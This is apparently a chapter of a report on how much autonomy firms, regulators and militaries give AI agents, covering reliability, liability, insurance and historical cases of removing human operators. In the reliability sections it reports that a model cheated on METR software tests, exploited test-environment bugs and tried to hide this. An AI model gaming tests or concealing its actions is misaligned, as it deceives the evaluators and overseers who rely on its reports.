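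A shopping agent can be biased without intending to deceive. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) treats such an agent as a function from information and prices to recommendations, and studies whether it recommends more expensive products to users who seem wealthier, even when those users have asked it not to. A system that did this would be biased whether it served as a tool or an agent, but a user of the tool could still decline to buy.

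### Load, stakes and uncertainty

The theory predicts that real authority will shift toward AI as overseers' workloads grow. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal investigates until the marginal cost of her attention equals its marginal benefit. If that marginal cost rises in proportion to the total attention she gives, doubling the number of agents halves her attention to each one. She also investigates less when agents are more reliable, because she gains less from it. Urgency makes her checks more cursory too, since delay reduces the benefit. Consistent with the prediction about workload, overloaded code reviewers in He and colleagues' study approved more changes without comment.

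Higher stakes should lead to less delegation, but only if the clerk can find out the answer herself. If every loss in the compensation example becomes ten times larger, the losses from delegating and from deciding without the information grow by the same factor, so her choice stays the same. Suppose instead that she can work out the right sum for €30 of her time, and that an error of the full €10,000 would cost the firm S. With a bias of 0.1, delegation costs 0.01 × S, so she should investigate once S exceeds €3,000. With a bias of 0.05, the threshold rises to €12,000. Small improvements in alignment can therefore justify delegating much more valuable decisions.

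Uncertainty can favor either more delegation or less. If the compensation could be anywhere up to €20,000, the expected loss from deciding without the information would be four times as large, and the clerk should tolerate twice as much bias. Firms should therefore delegate more when they understand the situation less well than the software does, but less when they don't understand the software. Both are often true in a new kind of work, and the theory gives no general answer for that case.

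These predictions are hard to test because real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often principals overrule their subordinates, but warn that subordinates don't propose what they expect to be rejected. The same problem could affect AI if training on people's approvals teaches a system to propose what they usually accept. A low refusal rate could then mean that the proposals are good, that people have approval fatigue, or that the system has learned which proposals they accept.

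## Reliability, liability, insurance and procurement

A firm buying AI software usually worries about how often the software will make mistakes and who will pay for them. These concerns can lead it to buy a bounded system even when a more autonomous agent scores higher. Economists' models of delegation focus instead on experts who want something different from the people relying on them.

### How errors accumulate

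If an agent must get all 100 steps of a task right and the steps are independent, 99 percent reliability per step gives it a 37 percent chance of success (0.99^100). At 99.9 percent per step, the chance is 90 percent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an agent with 99 percent reliability per step becomes more likely to fail than to succeed once a task reaches 69 steps.

That calculation is only a baseline, because real errors aren't independent and agents can sometimes repair them. An agent that misreads the currency on an order will probably repeat the mistake in every later calculation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes when their context already contains some of their own. Larger models had the same problem, though reasoning before answering reduced it. Dependence can also help, because if mistakes cluster in a few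 runs, more runs finish without any.

Self-correction can make an agent much more reliable. An agent that errs on one step in 100 but repairs nine in ten of its errors before they do harm succeeds about as often as one that errs on one step in 1,000. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* finds, in a mathematical model, that success on long tasks depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs its errors. But the paper also cites a study of 2,518 recorded runs in which agents often failed to recover from their first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. *LEAD* (2026) reports better recovery on long puzzles when the software splits the work into parts and looks a few steps ahead to check each one.

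A bounded system can get some of this benefit by stopping early. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, a 20-step job succeeds about 82 percent of the time. Returning the work for checking every 20 steps gives mistakes less time to spread, but a person or other software still has to detect them.

### Half the time and four times in five

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task it would complete half the time. The 80 percent horizon is the length it would complete 80 percent of the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and programs can score the results.

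The 80 percent horizon is much shorter than the 50 percent horizon, by a factor of four to six for the models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and only 27 minutes at 80 percent. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours at 50 percent. Its 80 percent horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, and 4 hours according to technology writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Despite this disagreement, the 80 percent figure is probably more reliable than the 50 percent figure, because only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

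Later measurements have been harder to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted its cheating. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The working-week figure probably refers to a 50 percent success rate, METR's usual headline measure. Results were much weaker where the work required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable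 Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR staff found none of the evaluations useful.

A firm that pays bills or treats patients needs an agent that succeeds much more than 80 percent of the time. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Toby Ord, 2025) suggests that an agent may have a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. If so, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would have a 99 percent horizon of roughly 14 minutes. METR's usual type of curve, drawn through a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, gives only about 4 minutes. Both figures are extrapolations, but they suggest that an agent that can complete two days' work half the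 time may be dependable only for jobs of about 15 minutes or less.

Ord later concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curve can't establish this. If half of all tasks carry a 1 percent risk of failure per minute and the other half 10 percent, the average risk starts at 5.5 percent. The risk within each task stays the same, but after half an hour the average among the runs still going has dropped to 1.5 percent, because most runs of the riskier tasks have already failed.

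Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs had been independent. A firm can therefore test which jobs an agent does correctly every time and limit it to those. Retrying the other jobs will often not help.

Reliability also seems to be lower in real work than on METR's tasks. Naam estimates 80 percent horizons of about 9 minutes for research work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' unaided success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October. Despite this rapid progress, a manager who delegates such a task should still expect it to fail. The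 failure may also be hard to notice. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

### What an auditor can check

Suppose the wholesaler can buy an agent that handles 99 percent of bills correctly, or a bounded system that handles 97 percent correctly and sends the rest to the clerk. Out of 500 bills a month, the agent makes five wrong payments, which cost €2,000 at €400 each. The bounded system sends the clerk 15 bills, which take €75 of her time at ten minutes each. The bounded system is far cheaper, despite handling fewer bills correctly, because it passes on the bills it can't handle instead of paying them wrongly. It would lose that advantage if it also made five undetected wrong payments.

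To show with 95 percent confidence that the agent's error rate is below 1 percent, the wholesaler's auditors would have to check about 300 randomly chosen payments and find no mistakes. To show that it is below 0.1 percent, they would need about 3,000. They would have to start again after each model update, because the new version might have a different error rate. A limit enforced by ordinary software is much easier to audit. The auditors can read the settings and try a few forbidden payments to confirm that the agent can't pay an unknown supplier or exceed €500.

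A log of every action helps the firm trace mistakes, and an unrestricted agent can have one too, but the agent must not be able to edit it. The Decoder reports that in METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and then tried to hide what it had done. The wholesaler should therefore have the payment function write the log rather than rely on the agent's account of its actions.

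### Liability as a price

Legal liability can make a firm pay for mistakes that hurt other people. Under negligence, a firm pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. In a well-known version of this test, which the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, a firm is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. This is the break-even rule for reviews, except that the firm has to count other people's losses. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Europe applies a form of strict liability to manufacturers of defective products.

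The table gives a firm's annual cost under the first two rules if its agent takes 10,000 actions a year and each harmful mistake costs an outsider €5,000. Human checks would cost €3 per action and prevent 80 percent of the harm. These figures are invented, and the table assumes that courts know them and that every victim sues.

| Rule | One mistake in 1,000, no checks | One in 1,000, with checks | One in 10,000, no checks | One in 10,000, with checks |
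|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | €0 | €30,000 | €0 | €30,000 |
| Negligence | €50,000 | €30,000 | €0 | €30,000 |
| Strict liability | €50,000 | €40,000 | €5,000 | €31,000 |

With the less reliable agent, both kinds of liability make it worth paying for checks that the firm would otherwise skip, but neither does with the more reliable one. A firm would save money by skipping checks if victims could rarely prove that it was careless, and carelessness is hard to prove when nobody can explain why a model acted as it did.

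Product liability affects the wholesaler less directly. The developer pays when a defect in its product causes harm, and will probably raise its price to cover some of the expected cost. Liability also gives the developer a reason to ship its agent with narrow permissions, or at least with warnings and records that would help it in court.

### Can a firm blame its AI?

From 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. Without this rule, if that defence succeeded, a firm whose clerk approved a harmful payment would be worse off in court than a rival whose AI system made the payment alone. The statute therefore removes one reason to eliminate human approval, although it doesn't reward firms for keeping it. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition narrow,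 and defendants can still dispute whether the system caused the harm or whether they could have foreseen it.

A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024 without a special statute. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot had told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

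The chatbot was a tool, since it gave an answer and the customer bought the tickets himself. A firm that sells advice from a tool can therefore be liable for it, at least when the person relying on it has little reason or ability to check it. A tool's mistake does harm only if somebody acts on it, while an agent can repeat the same mistake a thousand times overnight.

### What European law requires

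The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it covers AI and other software, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract, and failing to provide security updates can count as a defect, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Implementation may be uneven. Member states must change their own laws by the same date, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only about a third had published draft bills as the deadline approached.

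The directive will probably have little effect on office agents. It lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but doesn't let companies claim for lost money, so the wholesaler couldn't use it to recover a wrong payment. It matters more for an agent that controls someone's heating or gives medical advice. A company that substantially modifies a product can also become liable as its manufacturer.

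The directive does not make autonomy a defect. A court asks whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect. Narrow permissions would help a developer meet that standard by leaving fewer ways to cause harm, but so would extensive testing. The directive also creates disclosure obligations, as Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes. Good records become more valuable because a court can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence. Product Law Perspective (2026) advises businesses to review their product design, testing, updates, documentation and insurance, all of which a developer could do while still selling an agent with very few limits.

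The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating autonomy. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, reject its output and stop it. Other articles require these systems to keep logs automatically, and require the organisations using them to assign oversight to people with the right training and authority.

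Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The required oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context, so it can be enough for a person to monitor the system and intervene when needed. The exception is remote biometric identification, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. European legislators evidently could have required approval for most other systems too, but chose not to.

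These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In *The Liability Handover* (2026), Shaping Tomorrow expects the first disclosure orders under the new liability law in 2027 and 2028. European developers may therefore face claims over defective AI products before they have to make those products easy to oversee.

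### What insurers will cover

A firm is less influenced by liability if it can insure cheaply against claims. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from some policies. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions.

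Verisk, whose templates many insurers use, followed with standard wording in January 2026. One of its three new clauses removes general liability cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes the clause as optional. By July, an insurance lawyer quoted in Carrier Management (2026) had seen more and more insurers file to use the three clauses. But a Verisk vice president who helped write them didn't know how many insurers had adopted them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The law firm Fenwick says insurers that clarify their position on AI more often exclude it than expressly cover it.

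These exclusions give firms little reason to choose bounded systems. Verisk defines generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses. That definition covers both a program that drafts letters for a clerk and an agent that sends letters without anyone reading them first. A firm with this exclusion has a reason to use less AI in dangerous settings, but gets no discount for limiting what the AI can do.

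Insurers have good reason to be cautious even about an agent that rarely fails, because copies of a model share the same faults. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms that use the same model, each with a 1 percent chance of a €1 million loss in a year. The expected cost is €10 million, but if a single fault would affect all the firms at once, the insurer has a 1 percent chance of owing €1 billion. A hard cap on what each agent can spend would limit the size of that loss, whereas a lower average error rate would only make it less likely. Bounded systems should therefore be easier to insure once insurers take such limits into account when writing policies.

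Some insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI system performs worse than it did in Armilla's initial tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched the same year, links cover for agents to an audit against its own standard. Both arrangements reward developers for testing. An unrestricted agent could qualify if it tested well, although a system with a narrow job is much easier to test thoroughly.

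### What public buyers ask for

Governments can set conditions on the AI they buy without passing a law. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda in April 2025 on how federal agencies use and buy AI. The first, M-25-21, applies its main safeguards to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and ensure suitable human oversight. The second, M-25-22, directs agencies to write contracts that let them keep testing and monitoring what they buy.

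Whether a system counts as high-impact depends on what its output is used for, so a tool whose advice decides benefit claims falls under the same rules as an agent that decides them itself. An agency's chief AI officer can waive individual safeguards. A supplier could meet the rules by limiting what its agent can do, but good test results and an oversight plan might be enough.

The UK government's *AI Playbook* (2025) calls for meaningful human control "at the right stages". Where nobody can check each answer in real time, as with a public chatbot, it recommends thorough testing beforehand and regular checks afterwards. This is sensible for a chatbot, but it also lets a department follow the guidance while using a system without real-time human supervision. A supplier can meet most of these rules most cheaply by adding documents and logs to its existing product.

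### Approval in name only

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 payments, of which 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer might stop 80 of the wrong payments, while a reviewer with twelve seconds per payment might stop five. Both sign nearly 10,000 payments, so both satisfy a rule that requires human approval but checks only for a signature. The firm has a strong reason to choose the faster reviewer, who costs a fraction as much.

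*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people can't reliably do the oversight they require, so the policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability. The paper is about government, but a company has a similar incentive, because after an accident it can point to the employee who approved the action and had formal authority to stop it.

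The person who signs off on an AI's output may also be blamed for its errors. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The fine was reasonable because the lawyers had a duty to check the decisions and could have done so. Blaming a clerk whose employer gave her only twelve seconds to check the output would be much less reasonable.

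Courts may treat a decision as automated even when a person nominally makes it. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores, while lenders made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply when a human approver almost always accepts what the software proposes.

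Regulators and insurers could also require firms to test their reviewers with planted errors and report the catch rate and the time reviewers have for each case. A firm that couldn't afford to reach the required catch rate would have to slow the agent down, narrow its permissions, or show that the agent was safe without review, which only firms with very reliable agents could do.

### When the agent is the safer choice

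Liability and insurance favour the system whose harms cost less, and that may eventually be the autonomous agent. In the table above, once a strictly liable firm's agent is reliable enough, checks cost the firm more than they save. If people do the same work less reliably, an insurer might charge the firm more for keeping them in the role, and courts might come to regard it as careless to leave the work to a person.

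A 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's self-driving taxis with those of human drivers. The taxis had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims. Waymo has an interest in the result, but claims data are better evidence than most AI benchmarks.

Office agents might reach that point fairly soon. METR expects time horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a trend similar to those at 50 and 80 percent. If so, and if they double every 3.6 months, Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon was about nine months behind its 50 percent horizon, and its 99 percent horizon was about two years behind on the two rough extrapolations above. The reliability gap would then delay autonomous agents but not stop them. Naam disputes the trend because the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents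 could complete with 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's chart would predict.

A low average error rate wouldn't satisfy every insurer or court, because a year of good results is weak evidence about a fault that appears once in ten years and affects every customer at once. Insurers also need a long record of the same system doing the same kind of work. Waymo could supply one partly because its cars, though autonomous, drive only in areas the company has chosen and mapped. An agent that only pays small bills from known suppliers could build a comparable record within a few years, but this would be much harder for an agent that takes on any job a customer suggests.

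## Industries that kept or removed human operators

Owners and regulators have been deciding whether to remove human operators for more than a century. Most lifts and stock exchanges now run without them, as does a growing minority of metro lines. Airliners and freight trains still have crews, though smaller ones than before. Robotaxis have no drivers, but they depend on remote staff and on permits that regulators can withdraw.

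### Lifts

Passengers could work some lifts themselves by about 1900. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* describes a floor controller that John Ihlder designed in 1897, which appeared on an Otis electric lift by 1901. These early lifts generally answered one call at a time, which was too slow for a busy office tower. In another article in the series, Gray dates one of the first automatic traffic control systems for lifts to early 1925. Yet New York still had 35,000 lift operators in 1950, and 10,000 in 1963, according to a union president in a 1963 news story reproduced by Realtime1960s.

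Operators lasted that long partly because passengers trusted them. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* says operators still performed some essential tasks and made passengers feel secure. Gizmodo quotes Gray on people who stepped into a lift, saw no operator and walked straight back out. Unions encouraged these fears. In a 1953 report that Pessimists Archive reproduces, a union leader told tenants that operators prevented robberies and automatic lifts wouldn't lower their rent.

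Gizmodo treats a 1945 strike by New York's elevator operators as the turning point in the shift to automatic elevators, since it kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in taxes. The strike gave building owners a reason to automate. But 35,000 operators were still employed five years later, so if the strike was decisive, its effect was slow.

### Driverless metros

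At the end of 2023, about six in seven of the world's metro lines still had staff on their trains, more than 40 years after the first fully automated line opened in 1981. The *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020), by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), counted 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities at the end of 2018. UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) reports that by the end of 2023 such lines ran in 60 cities and made up 14 percent of the world's 831 metro lines, or about 116 lines. Six more opened in Riyadh in 2025, so the total is now probably above 120.

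Old equipment explains much of the delay in automating metro lines. To convert an existing line, a city has to upgrade the signals, modify or replace the trains and protect the platform edges. International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* reports that the investment can pay for itself within a decade if it coincides with the end of the old equipment's life. A new line avoids most of that expense. Rail UK quotes the chair of an industry observatory as saying that no city with an automated line has ever gone back.

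### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Toronto's stock exchange introduced computerised trading in 1977 and closed its trading floor in 1997. Trading firms had strong reasons to automate, because a person is far too slow to approve each order and a mistake loses money but doesn't kill anyone.

It can be expensive, though. On 1 August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error that lasted 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to a technician who installed new trading code on seven servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old program. On the eighth server the switch started that program, which no longer counted the shares it had already traded and so kept placing orders. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million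 trades.

Knight had people on the loop, but they couldn't stop the system in time. The system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but staff didn't usually read such emails. Senior employees then saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The software didn't enforce that limit, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, but this started the old program on those servers too. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports that investors saved the firm from bankruptcy and that it later merged with a rival.

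The SEC says a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. A person could easily have done this, because nobody needs to install code in milliseconds. The SEC also faults Knight for having no automatic control on orders just before they reached the market, which only software could have enforced. Knight could therefore have kept nearly all its speed by making its router a bounded system, as an SEC rule had in effect required since 2011.

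### Why airliners still have two pilots

Airliners have been able to land automatically since the 1960s, and automation has replaced the radio operator, navigator and flight engineer who once flew with the pilots. Manufacturers now want to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights need fewer pilots.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began studying single-pilot operations in 2021. In June 2025 it concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot is as safe as two, AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the agency will reconsider only after manufacturers develop and test "smart cockpits" that can monitor the pilot's health and provide an autonomous backup. EASA had already delayed its decision on reduced-crew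 operations from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*.

EASA commissioned *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) from outside experts. They considered shifts in which one pilot would be alone for up to two and a half hours. They cite a simulation in which pilots noticed a colleague's incapacitation after 90 seconds on average, and judge that existing sensors can't match this. A pilot who has just woken may also think poorly for up to 35 minutes. In one of the project's simulator scenarios, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only when the second pilot returned. Another experiment found no effect of recent sleep on performance, but it had few participants.

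Rutten and colleagues also expected little economic benefit. A hypothetical example shows why. If a pilot costs €200 an hour and the aircraft carries 200 passengers, removing the pilot saves each passenger €1 an hour. If a crash costs €2 billion, one extra crash in 10 million flight hours would cancel the saving. No simulator study could detect so small an increase in risk.

Pilots' unions also opposed the plan, and AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) presents EASA's pause as following that opposition. The agency's stated reasons concern safety, and the research supports them, so it's hard to say how much the unions influenced the decision.

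### The second person on a freight train

The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless iron ore trains in Western Australia since 2018, on its own tracks in a remote region. American freight railroads are still arguing about whether they may use one-person crews. Their crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The engineer drives, and the conductor manages the train and handles breakdowns and other unusual situations.

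Since June 2024 a federal rule has required two crew members on trains by default. Small railroads can continue one-person operations they had already run for two years, or start new ones that carry no hazardous materials. The largest freight railroads need approval from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to use one-person crews, and must show that one person would be at least as safe as two. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule in August 2026 by two votes to one.

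The FRA had no accident statistics showing that one-person crews were more dangerous. It relied on the growing length of trains, studies of crews' work and accounts from railway workers. One former engineer described a conductor who ran to the front of the locomotive to warn a child on the track after the child didn't respond to the horn and bell. The FRA also found that conductors perform eight safety functions that automatic train control doesn't. National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* replies that one-person trains have been operating safely.

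The best-known accident involving a one-person train crew happened in 2013, when an oil train derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec and the fires and explosions killed 47 people. The accident doesn't show whether one-person crews are less safe, because the train had rolled away while parked and unattended, and Canadian investigators couldn't establish that a second crew member would have prevented the disaster.

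Serious accidents are so rare that the decision on crew size depends heavily on which side has the burden of proof. In 2019 the FRA declined to regulate crew size because its data didn't show that one-person crews were less safe. The current rule requires the largest railroads to show that one person is as safe as two, so sparse data now count against them. The burden could shift again. *GOP takes another whack at FRA's train-crew rule* (Progressive Railroading, 2025) reports that a Republican congressman introduced a bill to repeal the rule in September 2025.

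### Robotaxis and their remote staff

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. The economic pressure to remove the human operator is much stronger for taxis than for aviation. A driver who earns €20 an hour and completes two trips an hour adds €10 to the cost of each trip.

Waymo still uses remote human assistants, but few per car. In February 2026 it said that about 70 were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. When a car can't interpret a situation, such as a blocked lane, it sends a request to an assistant, who suggests what to do while the car continues to drive itself. The ratio excludes workers who clean, charge and retrieve the cars. In 2023 the New York Times reported that Waymo's rival Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers per vehicle.

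A small remote staff is enough only if the cars don't all need help at once. When a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests to the remote staff at about the same time. The staff fell behind, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

A single accident can badly hurt a robotaxi company, as it did Cruise, which General Motors owned. In October 2023, one of Cruise's cars struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, citing safety and the company's misleading account of the accident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

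### Watching a machine that seldom fails

Waymo's human assistants respond when a car sends a request for help. People find it much harder to notice a failure without an alert while the machine seems to be working. Psychologists call the resulting lapse in monitoring automation complacency.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave volunteers a simulated cockpit in which they steered and managed fuel while software watched the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the faults the software missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82 percent when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the missed faults, so competing work seems to be a large part of the problem. Bailey and Scerbo later found that people monitored a system less well as it became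 more reliable. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are susceptible to complacency too, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

People who supervise automated systems also become inattentive outside the laboratory. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the employee who was supposed to be watching the road looked at her phone. American investigators blamed her distraction and Uber's failure to guard against complacency. Approval fatigue, in which users of AI agents stop checking the actions they are asked to approve, is probably a related problem.

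Complacency weakens the case for keeping people who only monitor, but not for keeping people with other duties, such as a second pilot who talks to controllers and cross-checks decisions, or a conductor who inspects the train. Some locomotives also have a device that monitors the engineer, sounds an alarm after a period of inactivity and then applies the brakes.

### Which causes mattered most

The table gives rough judgements for the six industries.

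| Industry | Labour saving per customer | Worst plausible failure | Can the machine safely stop? | Who can keep the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts | Large | A few deaths | Yes | Building owner |
| Metros | Small | Many deaths | Usually | City authorities |
| Trading | Large | Collapse of a firm, disrupted markets | Usually | Trading firm |
| Airliners | Small | Hundreds of deaths | No | Aviation regulator |
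| Freight trains | Small | Dozens of deaths | Yes, but someone may have to secure it | Rail regulator |
| Robotaxis | Large | A few deaths | Usually, but it may block the road | Mostly state regulators |

Whether the machine can safely stop seems to fit these cases better than labour costs or union strength. A faulty lift can stay stopped until a mechanic arrives, but an airliner has to keep flying until it can land. Labour costs don't explain everything, since cities automated metro lines on which one driver serves hundreds of passengers. Union strength doesn't either, since lift operators lost their jobs despite being organised well enough to paralyse New York. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, though, and both industries that kept their operators have national safety regulators, which could also explain the difference.

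Many office agents are more like lifts, in that they can stop partway through a task and do little harm. The wholesaler's software, for example, can stop in the middle of a batch of bills. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records could leave doctors without them, and a weapon that stops in combat may leave its own side exposed.

### How far history carries over to AI agents

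The older machines each did one job in a setting that engineers could control. Metro builders enclosed the track and often put doors along the platforms. A firm can similarly restrict an invoice agent to a fixed list of suppliers and a payment ceiling, but it can't easily set such limits for an agent that accepts any request.

The long delays are also a poor guide to how quickly AI will become autonomous. Owners had to replace lifts, trains and signals, but a software company can make an agent more autonomous with an update. Anthropic did roughly that when it changed the default mode for most new Claude Code sessions. Public trust may also build faster, because millions of people can try an agent in its first week.

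The evidence is harder to collect when the technology improves faster. EASA spent four years studying one change to cockpits whose design stayed much the same. An AI developer may release several models in that time. Regulators would therefore have to test agents much faster, or write rules about what agents may do that apply whichever model they use.

Airlines, railroads and robotaxi companies also need official permission to operate, which a regulator can revoke. Most firms that deploy office agents need no such permission, so they can remove clerks without asking anyone, as building owners could with lift operators. Their main reasons to keep clerks are potential losses from mistakes, liability, and the reluctance of customers or staff. Firms without a regulator would therefore probably keep a person in charge for less time than airlines and railroads have.

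## Military pressure toward autonomous weapons

Armies are under more pressure than airlines or accounts offices to remove people quickly, because their enemies try to stop human operators from doing their jobs. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, so the drone has to finish its task alone or fail. Fast missiles, or many attackers at once, can leave too little time for a person to approve each shot.

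How much autonomy these problems require depends on whether software takes over navigation, target selection or the decision to attack. Target selection means picking out the object to hit, and the decision to attack means judging that hitting it now is right, given what is around it. A cruise missile that follows a stored map to a bridge navigates by itself, but people chose the bridge and ordered the strike. Just Security, an American legal journal, complained in July 2026 that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

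### The last few hundred metres

Pilots usually steer small attack drones by video sent over a radio link. The link tends to weaken as the drone drops behind trees or buildings, and jammers near the target weaken it further, so it often fails when accurate steering matters most. Jammers can also block satellite navigation. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that is autonomous only in navigation. When jammed, it can return home or fly on until it recovers the signal.

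Terminal guidance lets a drone continue its attack after it loses the video link to its pilot. The pilot flies toward a truck, for example, and marks it on the screen. The software stores the truck's appearance, looks for it in each new frame, and steers to keep it centred. When the link fails, the drone keeps correcting its course until it hits the truck. According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, Ukraine's systems cover the final 100 to 1,000 metres, which would take 4 to 40 seconds at 25 metres a second.

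The pilot still chose the target and decided to attack, but may no longer be able to cancel. If a bus stops beside the truck after the link fails, nobody can call off the strike. An artillery crew has the same problem once it has fired a shell.

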